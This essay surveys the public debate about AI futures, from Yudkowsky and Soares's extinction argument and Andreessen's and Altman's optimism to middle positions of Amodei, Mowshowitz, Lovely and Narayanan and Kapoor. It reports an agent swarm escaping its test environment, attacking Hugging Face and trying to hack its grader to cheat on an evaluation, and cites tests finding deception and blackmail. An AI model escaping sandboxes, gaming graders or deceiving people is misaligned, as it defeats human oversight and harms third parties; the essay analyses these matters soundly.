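# Between doom and utopia: the middle path in public debate about AI, and how AI compares with past technological revolutions

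## The two opposed pictures of AI's future

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that requires thought when people do it, such as writing, programming, planning and diagnosing illness. People disagree sharply about where it leads, and public debate tends to run between two accounts. The catastrophic framing focuses on the danger of human extinction and usually leads to calls to stop development, while supporters of the utopian framing expect abundance and the end of disease and usually want to build faster. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes the debate in similar terms, and eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes "warring camps" and "a cautious middle". McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio, instead finds a whole range of competing voices. Her description is more accurate,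 but most of the other voices define themselves against these two framings, so it helps to know what the main texts on each side claim.

All sides of the debate use a few common terms. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so people could survive one but never regain control over their future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system with a wide range of human-level mental abilities. Because "human-level" can mean almost anything, the stricter term "strong AGI" is useful. It means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A general-purpose technology has uses across the whole economy and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity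 did. Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't imply that it will match or outdo people.

### The catastrophic framing

The main text of the doom picture is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they insist that this is not hyperbole.

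The argument starts from how companies make AI systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares say are "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that engineers start with billions of random numbers and use an automatic procedure to repeatedly adjust each one to make correct outputs more likely, rather than writing a language model's behaviour line by line. The resulting model works, but nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation.

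They then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in a thin sense of "want". A strong chess program protects its queen and lays traps because such moves win games, and an onlooker can predict its play by supposing that it wants to win. But a system's wants may differ from the ones its trainers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food by giving them a liking for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with some odd preference that looks like helpfulness in training but no longer leads to helpful behaviour once the system has more power over its surroundings. The AI could then harm people without malice, as people destroy the forests of orangutans because they want the land.

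The last step in the argument is that humanity would lose the contest. A superintelligence could think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes, and use science that nobody has yet worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Humanity would also get no second try. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, whose defects they often discover only after launch, when the probe is out of reach.

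They therefore call for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, because a ban in one country would not stop the work in others. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same site, would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require advance notice of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors from a new international agency. Another MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay the technology, possibly for decades.

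Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the argument leaves open how hard alignment is (steering an AI system's goals so that it acts as people want), whether a misaligned system would win, and what would happen in the years before one existed. His best point, about the space probe, is that AI companies can pause, test and change their systems, whereas evolution had no engineer to do this. They could also use each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever works on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that is strong enough. That would be decisive if there were a sharp break between the two, but Kraus finds that they never make clear why they expect one. He also thinks it is too early for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

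People who take the danger seriously differ widely on how likely it is. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested that a 10 percent chance of human extinction within 20 years is a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion he put the risk above 50 percent. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, quotes both of Hinton's numbers (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

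### The utopian framing

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early and forceful case for AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He holds that more technology can solve any material problem and that AI should be thought of as "a universal problem solver". He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, so slowing it down causes avoidable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names for what he describes as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. He advises people to build and to remove whatever stops them from building.

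Andreessen rejects the word "utopian". He says he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and one of his headings reads "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". The label still seems fair, because in the same text he looks forward to a population of 50 billion and to goods as cheap as pencils. He concedes in passing that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from people by making decisions for them, but he thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for this.

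Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the calmer version, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. "Singularity" is an old term for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman expects it to arrive gradually, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. "The takeoff has started," he writes. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that AI may do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. In his account, whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will get rich so fast that it can afford policies nobody could consider before. He recommends first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country holds too much of it.

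### A shared premise, and the people who reject it

Altman agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more than their tone suggests. All three expect machines to surpass people, and all three think that AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress. They disagree mostly about whether alignment can be solved before superintelligence arrives. Altman makes solving it his first step, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do it with present knowledge.

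The common claim that both sides expect all this soon is only roughly right. By June 2026, Altman thought AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that it may take another ten years or a breakthrough may come tomorrow, and that governments should act without waiting to find out. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades.

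Andreessen fits the pattern less well. He predicts an "intelligence takeoff", but one that expands what people can do, and he says people will always be the masters of technology. He never says that AI will surpass them. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argues that this is typical. He says most of the supposed optimists do not believe in superintelligence; they see Silicon Valley's latest hype cycle and happen to like hype cycles. He calls them "normalizers" and puts people who worry about biased algorithms or monopolies in the same camp, since they too view AI as they would social media or cryptocurrency.

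So there are at least three camps, and the third rejects the premise the other two share rather than sitting halfway between them. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if a biologist started planning for the return of the dinosaurs, colleagues would demand to know why anyone expected dinosaurs. He complains that people in some AI safety circles take superintelligence as "an article of faith". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The draft treaty gives that charge some support, because it defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A treaty has practical reasons to define a thing by the harm it could do, but the same definition would be useless as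 a premise in an argument about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the book's website, instead defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human intelligence that no group of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. That definition leaves the AI's goals open but assumes it would win a contest with people.

Another group of critics cares most about the harms AI already causes. In March 2023, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe in *Views on AI aren't binary*, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Researchers who work on discrimination and other social harms attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement about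 whether AI escaping human control is a serious or negligible possibility in the foreseeable future. They also warn that such a neat division stereotypes the two groups, whose members support many of the same policies.

By autumn 2026 the liveliest exchanges were between people who fear extinction and people who doubt the warnings, and almost no utopians took part. The news site Zeteo paired an essay by Soares, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), with one by Paris Marx, a technology critic sceptical of such warnings. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that AI might not be so dangerous, and the blogger Scott Alexander answered him angrily in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

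### The word "doomer"

Many people in the AI debate call anyone on the worried side a "doomer", and many of the people so labelled object. Yglesias explains their objection by comparing them to people who want to regulate electricity. A completely unregulated electricity industry would cause intolerable pollution and death, yet nobody calls those who want to regulate it "electricity doomers". They argue that a very useful technology does great damage if people are careless with it. Yglesias says most people who raise safety concerns about AI are making the same kind of argument, and few of them think humanity is doomed.

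The comparison suits people who want rules for AI better than it suits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop a whole line of research. But even their claim is conditional. AI Frontiers notes that they chose the "if" in their book's title deliberately, and the last part of the book is about how humanity could survive. People who use the label can still point to a 2022 post by Yudkowsky, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he called survival "unattainable".

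The labels were set early. *An AI Realist Manifesto*, a forum post written before Twitter was renamed X, divides the debate into "Doomers" and "Foomers", its term for the people who build AI, and claims a "reasonable center" for its author. One reader replied that most people working full-time on AGI safety were already somewhere between the two, and that the press quotes the extremes because they get attention.

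### What AI can do in late 2026

Part of this dispute is about facts, and the evidence has changed. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, could already take over software tasks lasting hours in 2025. They now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In spring 2026 Anthropic found that its model Mythos could break into computer systems at a level that Yudkowsky and colleagues compare to a nation-state's. AI had already exceeded forecasts in mathematics. People with the best records in forecasting tournaments had given it a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, and it did so in July of that year. People's control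 over AI is less certain than its abilities. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation. An analyst quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. That counts against Altman's remark, the same month, that "we are now, like, in the singularity". It does less to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about systems that pursue success by means nobody intended.

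This evidence makes it very hard to defend the strongest form of scepticism, that AI is a bubble and may never amount to anything. It does not rule out the milder sceptical view that AI is powerful in the way electricity is, nor does it prove that superintelligence is near.

### Why the argument turns to history

Nearly everyone here appeals to the past. Altman expects people to find new work because they did so after the industrial revolution, and Andreessen cites 300 years in which technology raised wages. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that states have held back from building the largest nuclear warheads and some of the worst biological weapons. They also note that about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* predicted that powered flight was at least a million years away.

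Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who set out to describe the good AI could do, show why it is hard to choose a precedent for it. They write that industrialisation replaced part of people's manual labour with something cheaper and more powerful, and that AI could transform life as much by doing the same for mental labour. But mental labour includes making decisions, and handing decisions to machines gives them power. They consider this riskier than handing over manual work.

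Two questions remain. The first is where a reasonable person should stand on the catastrophic and utopian pictures. The second is whether AI resembles printing, industrialisation and electricity in size and speed, or differs in kind, with some new property that makes those cases an unreliable guide. The second question affects the first because the most developed middle position assumes that AI will behave like earlier technologies. If AI spreads over decades, as firms and laws adjust to it, both pictures overstate how suddenly things will change, and people will have time to correct their mistakes. But if AI takes over the decisions by which people would correct them, the way societies coped with steam and electricity is much weaker evidence that they will cope again, and a middle position would need other grounds.

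## What a middle path can mean

People who reject both the catastrophic and the utopian framing often recommend a middle path, but they don't agree on what it is. At least five separate claims go by that name:

- A moderate forecast, on which AI will matter a great deal but will bring neither extinction nor universal abundance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for one in their thesis that AI is a normal technology.
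- A wide spread of probabilities, with real weight on disaster, on enormous benefit and on everything in between.
- A sober tone, meaning that people should discuss AI calmly and from evidence, without prophecy or salesmanship.
- A moderate policy, which goes further than leaving companies alone but stops short of a ban.
- A refusal of the choice, on the grounds that "doom or utopia?" is the wrong question.

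Different evidence counts against each of these. Events could prove a moderate forecast wrong. A spread of probabilities is much harder to refute, because almost any single outcome is compatible with it, and only a long record of forecasts can show whether someone's probabilities are any good. A tone is neither true nor false, though it can mislead people or put them off. Whether a policy is better than the alternatives depends on costs and enforcement as well as on how dangerous AI is. Refusing a choice makes sense only if the options leave something out.

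### How the claims come apart

Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to human extinction from AI, a 60 percent chance to abundance of the kind Altman describes, and a 30 percent chance to anything in between. She spreads her probabilities across both extremes and can explain them calmly, but she doesn't expect a moderate outcome.

With these numbers, she doesn't have to favor a moderate policy either. More than eight billion people are alive today, so a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths. A measure that lowered the chance to 9 percent would save about 80 million lives in expectation, even without counting people not yet born. She could reasonably support a very expensive measure, or a ban, if she thought it would work. She could also reasonably oppose a ban if she thought it would fail, a worse government would build the technology instead,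 or the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. To choose a policy, she also has to judge how much it would reduce the danger and what expense and harm it would cause.

Events at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to this example in September 2026. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with him and put the chance of this happening in the next decade at more than 10 percent. The two broadly agreed about the danger but made opposite decisions about whether to work there.

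Someone with a far milder forecast than Hubinger's can also oppose the industry. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity. But he thinks what the big technology companies are already doing is bad enough to justify a movement against them, and that fear of extinction may help to fuel it.

Tone is also separate from how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Ten days after Coxon's resignation, the commentator Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the recent conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible". Someone could agree with that whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 30 percent. MIRI's staff often predict calmly that everyone will die.

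### Amodei's rules for discussing risk

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is probably the most prominent person readers place in the middle. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* sets out three rules for talking about the dangers of AI.

His first rule is to "avoid doomerism". He uses the term for both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk in general. He complains that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He blames them for a political backlash, though testing that claim would require evidence about how audiences respond to alarm. He writes that by 2026 politicians cared mostly about AI's opportunities, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

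He then asks people to acknowledge uncertainty, since AI may advance more slowly than he expects, the dangers he describes may never appear, and he may have missed others. His last rule is to intervene "as surgically as possible". He wants companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass some binding rules, but he wants those rules to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary, because regulation often backfires and the people who doubt the danger might be right. He also sees "a decent chance" that much stronger action will eventually be justified, if stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger turns up.

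These rules amount to a sober tone, a wide spread of probabilities and, as of January, a moderate policy, but not a moderate forecast. The forecast in the rest of the essay is about as far from moderate as Altman's predictions. Amodei describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away. If the present trend continues, he writes, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

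To show what that would mean, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one that anybody else takes. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power, what it would do to everybody else's jobs, and what else such rapid change might upset. Amodei thinks a competent official would call it perhaps the most serious security threat in a century. He also says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

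Amodei does take a position between two extremes on whether very capable AI systems would turn against people. Some say this can't happen because companies train AI to follow instructions. Amodei replies that tests have already found deception, blackmail and cheating. Others say training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. He replies that this is a loose argument about incentives, mistaken for proof, and that people who build these systems learn how often simple theories about them are wrong. He accepts a "more moderate and more robust" pessimism, which holds that AI systems develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be persistent and some destructive, and that the combination could threaten humanity in a very capable system. For example, a system might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or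 develop what would count in a person as a paranoid personality. Amodei has separate evidence against each extreme, so his position is more than a compromise between them.

Journalists and analysts drew different lessons from Amodei's essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world and highlighted the passages on attacks that could kill millions, authoritarian governments, and the danger posed by AI companies themselves. An analysis in Lawfare read it as a lesson in humility for legislators, and stressed Amodei's wish to spare smaller companies and his remark that an honest search for evidence might also show a lack of danger. Both readings are fair, because Axios was reporting his forecast and Lawfare his views on policy. But it is a mistake to conclude from his preference for light rules that he expects AI's effects to be mild.

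### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI in great detail and is more worried about it than Amodei, liked much of Amodei's essay but not its treatment of people like him. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the essay "an attempt to look like a sensible middle ground" and describes it as "asymmetric bothsidesism". He thinks Amodei appears even-handed but criticises the worried side more harshly, although that side is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz links to a summary of the essay, with three million views, that presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

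He objects to the word "doomerism", which he regards as a slur, and to "quasi-religious", which he thinks discredits people without answering their arguments. He says that any plain description of the likely results of building such machines will sound like science fiction. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never says which critics he means, so nobody can check whether he describes them correctly. Stewart also thinks Amodei puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Amodei asks for definitive proof of disaster before the company changes course, but Stewart thinks the company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world.

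Their sharpest factual disagreement is about what pessimists assume. Amodei says pessimists picture an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas real models pick up a mix of humanlike motives from the text they are trained on. Mowshowitz calls this a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's answer that thought experiments use an AI that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that an AI that also wanted a hundred other things would have just as much use for power.

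I think Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. But Amodei also doubts that models pursue their goals so single-mindedly, and adding more goals doesn't answer that. Mowshowitz replies that the messiness reflects the limits of today's models and will fade as they improve, much as people become more efficient when they master a subject. The comparison with human experts is weak support for this prediction about future systems.

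The charge of false balance is only partly fair. Amodei calls it absurd to say there is nothing to worry about, criticises American policymakers who deny the risks, and spends most of the essay on how things could go badly wrong. The charge is stronger on tone and burden of proof. He dismisses the pessimists' argument as a theory with hidden assumptions, then offers "our odds are good" without giving comparable evidence in the same passage.

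Amodei could answer Mowshowitz by naming the people he has in mind and taking on the best published version of their argument, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He could also hold his optimism to the standard of proof he sets for their pessimism. Most usefully, he could say in advance what evidence would make him support stronger measures. Otherwise, even an honest person can use "wait for better evidence" to justify waiting forever.

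Mowshowitz doesn't oppose moderation itself. He agrees about uncertainty, and he agrees that interventions should be surgical as long as they still work, though he says Anthropic used that argument against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill he considered surgical already. He thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake. He also expects AI to advance more slowly than Amodei does, and puts the chance of "powerful AI" by the end of 2027 below 10 percent. Yet he favors more demanding policy than Amodei, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale from calm to alarmed.

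### What the "pacing" essays changed

Amodei soon had to apply his own condition about evidence. He was already impatient with politics in his next essay, June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

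Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

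He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman as replying that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms.

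In this essay Amodei writes, "We have sought a middle way." He means a business strategy between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and rivals would copy it. This moderate policy doesn't depend on a moderate forecast about AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that companies shouldn't decide what counts as the middle path. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and for that reason he doesn't want the industry to police itself. His objection applies whether the chance of extinction is zero or 50 percent.

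In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced systems generally. He wanted any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. These proposals go well beyond the light rules of January. He had said he would support such measures if the evidence got worse, so his January call for evidence was more than an excuse for delay. That answers part of Mowshowitz's objection, although Amodei specified what evidence would justify stricter rules only after he believed it had appeared.

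He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In September he had said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

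Critics who want more doubt that this would provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal, resuming slowly only if China won't agree.

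The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the point more rudely in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, when in his view the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. In that essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so the waits would total 84 days.

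Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step", so treating it as the whole proposal is a little unfair. But driving slowly towards a cliff is useful only if the driver can see more as a result. Amodei believes the driver will, because researchers would use the time to study their models. Lifland expects the fog to take many years to clear. If he is right, slowing down without stopping may give very little of the safety that stopping would.

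In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do. Probabilities are still useful. Someone could think the chance of disaster is 2 percent if developers are careful and 30 percent if they aren't, and her overall figure would then depend on how careful she expects them to be. A single number doesn't show this, so it's worth asking people which policies they are assuming when they give one. Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He thinks Anthropic's whole strategy depends on the belief that competent management and "a moderate amount of caution" will be enough. But he agrees with Amodei that states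 should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

### Refusing the choice

Pope Leo XIV writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Vatican, 2026) that the true choice is between two paths of development, not between enthusiasm and fear. The document is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to the condition of workers in the industrial age. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a social question of the same sort.

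Leo refuses to choose between enthusiasm and fear, but this doesn't commit him to a moderate forecast or a moderate policy. Enthusiasm and fear are attitudes, and someone could decline to be governed by either and still think that extinction was likely, or that it was impossible. The better path might also require drastic changes from the one companies are on now.

But his contrast depends on the factual assumption that people will be able to choose between paths. Amodei makes the same assumption when he says that the important question is how to build AI as well as whether to. Yudkowsky and Soares deny it for superintelligence built with present methods, because they think the builder's intentions and values will make no difference to the result. Leo's point is sound if they are wrong, and probably also for every kind of AI short of superintelligence, but he can't use it to show that they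 are wrong.

In *Obsolete*, his 2026 book on the race to replace human workers, the journalist Garrison Lovely promises to cut through "false binaries" such as whether AI is an existing harm or an existential threat. AI could easily be both. According to Christopher Webb's review in Jacobin, Lovely divides the debate into worriers, accelerationists and critics who doubt that AGI is possible, then proposes a fourth position, the "reformer". Reformers believe that present harms and possible catastrophes have the same causes: "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". Webb's examples are chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and the possibility that AGI becomes a serious security risk.

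Lovely also wants people to think of AGI as a machine that produces labour rather than as a new kind of brain. He accepts the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. On this view, people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs have a common opponent, and they waste effort fighting each other.

Lovely takes a fourth position outside the usual camps, but neither his forecast nor his policy is moderate. In *Arrêter l'IA ?* (September 2026), a French translation of his article for the Guardian, he argued that people had begun to lose control of AI almost as soon as it became possible to do so. The headline said it was time to shut AI down. Lovely is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on policy than Amodei is, even though he refuses to join the worriers.

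His argument from common causes works best for the harms that companies could prevent if they took more time and care. A firm racing its rivals has a reason to skimp on protecting teenagers and on testing for dangerous behaviour, and the same law could deal with both. The argument is weaker for alignment. If nobody knows how to control the goals of a very capable system, an accountable public laboratory with no competitors could still build one that escaped its control. Reform would make it easier for such a laboratory to wait until it knew how, but it wouldn't solve the technical problem.

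## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, set out their moderate forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay of April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Such technologies can transform a society, but they do so over decades and through the choices of the people and organisations that adopt them.

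"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A reader can accept one of these without the others. For instance, they may agree that today's chatbots are tools but doubt that the agents of 2035 will be. The paper gives no probabilities for its prediction and describes it as the median outcome. That is not enough to settle an argument about catastrophe, because someone can be right about the median and badly wrong about the worst 5 percent of outcomes.

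### Why a better model takes years to change a hospital

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their framework from research on how earlier inventions spread. They distinguish between a new method, a product built on it, and the product's diffusion through society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early use and later adaptation. That makes four stages. Different factors slow each one, and each has its own kind of evidence. Here are the stages for a hospital that wants AI to detect sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days.

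| Stage | In the hospital | What slows it | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | A model learns to recognise sepsis in old patient records | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | A company turns the model into an alert system | The model is capable but unreliable | Studies of whether it helps its users |
| Early use | Some doctors start to rely on the alerts | People take time to learn, and mistakes are dangerous | Surveys |
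| Adaptation | The hospital reorganises staff and responsibilities | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly | Economic statistics |

The software company Epic sold a tool of this sort. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alerts. One clue the model used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records contained that clue, but a tool meant to warn doctors before they start treatment can't rely on it.

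Even a correctly reported accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. The model is right about 90 percent of the patients with sepsis and 90 percent of those without it. But a nurse who answers an alert finds sepsis less than one time in six, so the model might still not be worth using.

Narayanan calls this the gap between capability and reliability. He adds that tests often measure the wrong thing. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but the exam doesn't test most of the work lawyers do.

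Even if the company fixes its product, doctors still have to learn when to trust it. The hospital has to decide who answers alerts at night, whether a nurse may start treatment based on one, and who is responsible when an alert is wrong. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration also regulates medical devices. Narayanan compares this last stage to the slow electrification of factories.

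If training a model takes one year, building the product takes two, early use takes three and reorganisation takes six, the whole process takes twelve years. A breakthrough that cut training to a day would save only about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give little weight to how fast models improve.

Slow adoption can also slow the improvement of the models themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but it took two decades because each improvement justified only slightly more driving on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so more of its progress is limited in this way.

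Alexander and his co-authors replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think it focuses on the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Alexander is a doctor, and he and a growing number of his colleagues type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask what they have missed, without needing a hospital committee's approval. They also ask why AI should need decades to learn to drive when teenagers learn in months. A system that needed as few examples as a person does would avoid much of the limit on how fast AI can learn such tasks.

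Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that asking AI for a second opinion is a sensible use of an unreliable tool, since the doctor still decides. Malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing the decision over. Both sides of the debate could be describing the same doctor. His habits show that doctors can start using helpful AI before their hospital adopts it, which the original essay underrated, but not that hospitals will soon let AI choose treatments.

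### Keeping people in charge

The second part of the argument is about a future with far more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. A model might be able to work out how to transfer money between banks, but it can't move any until someone gives it access to an account. People can therefore limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes. Narayanan was still making this case in October 2026, on an episode of The Ezra Klein Show called *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

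People would control AI with familiar tools, such as auditing systems before they go into use and monitoring them afterwards. Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it, and he points out that the industrial revolution redefined work almost as completely. His case study is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now project that the profession will grow for decades, although Narayanan knows of no particular ability at which radiologists beat AI.

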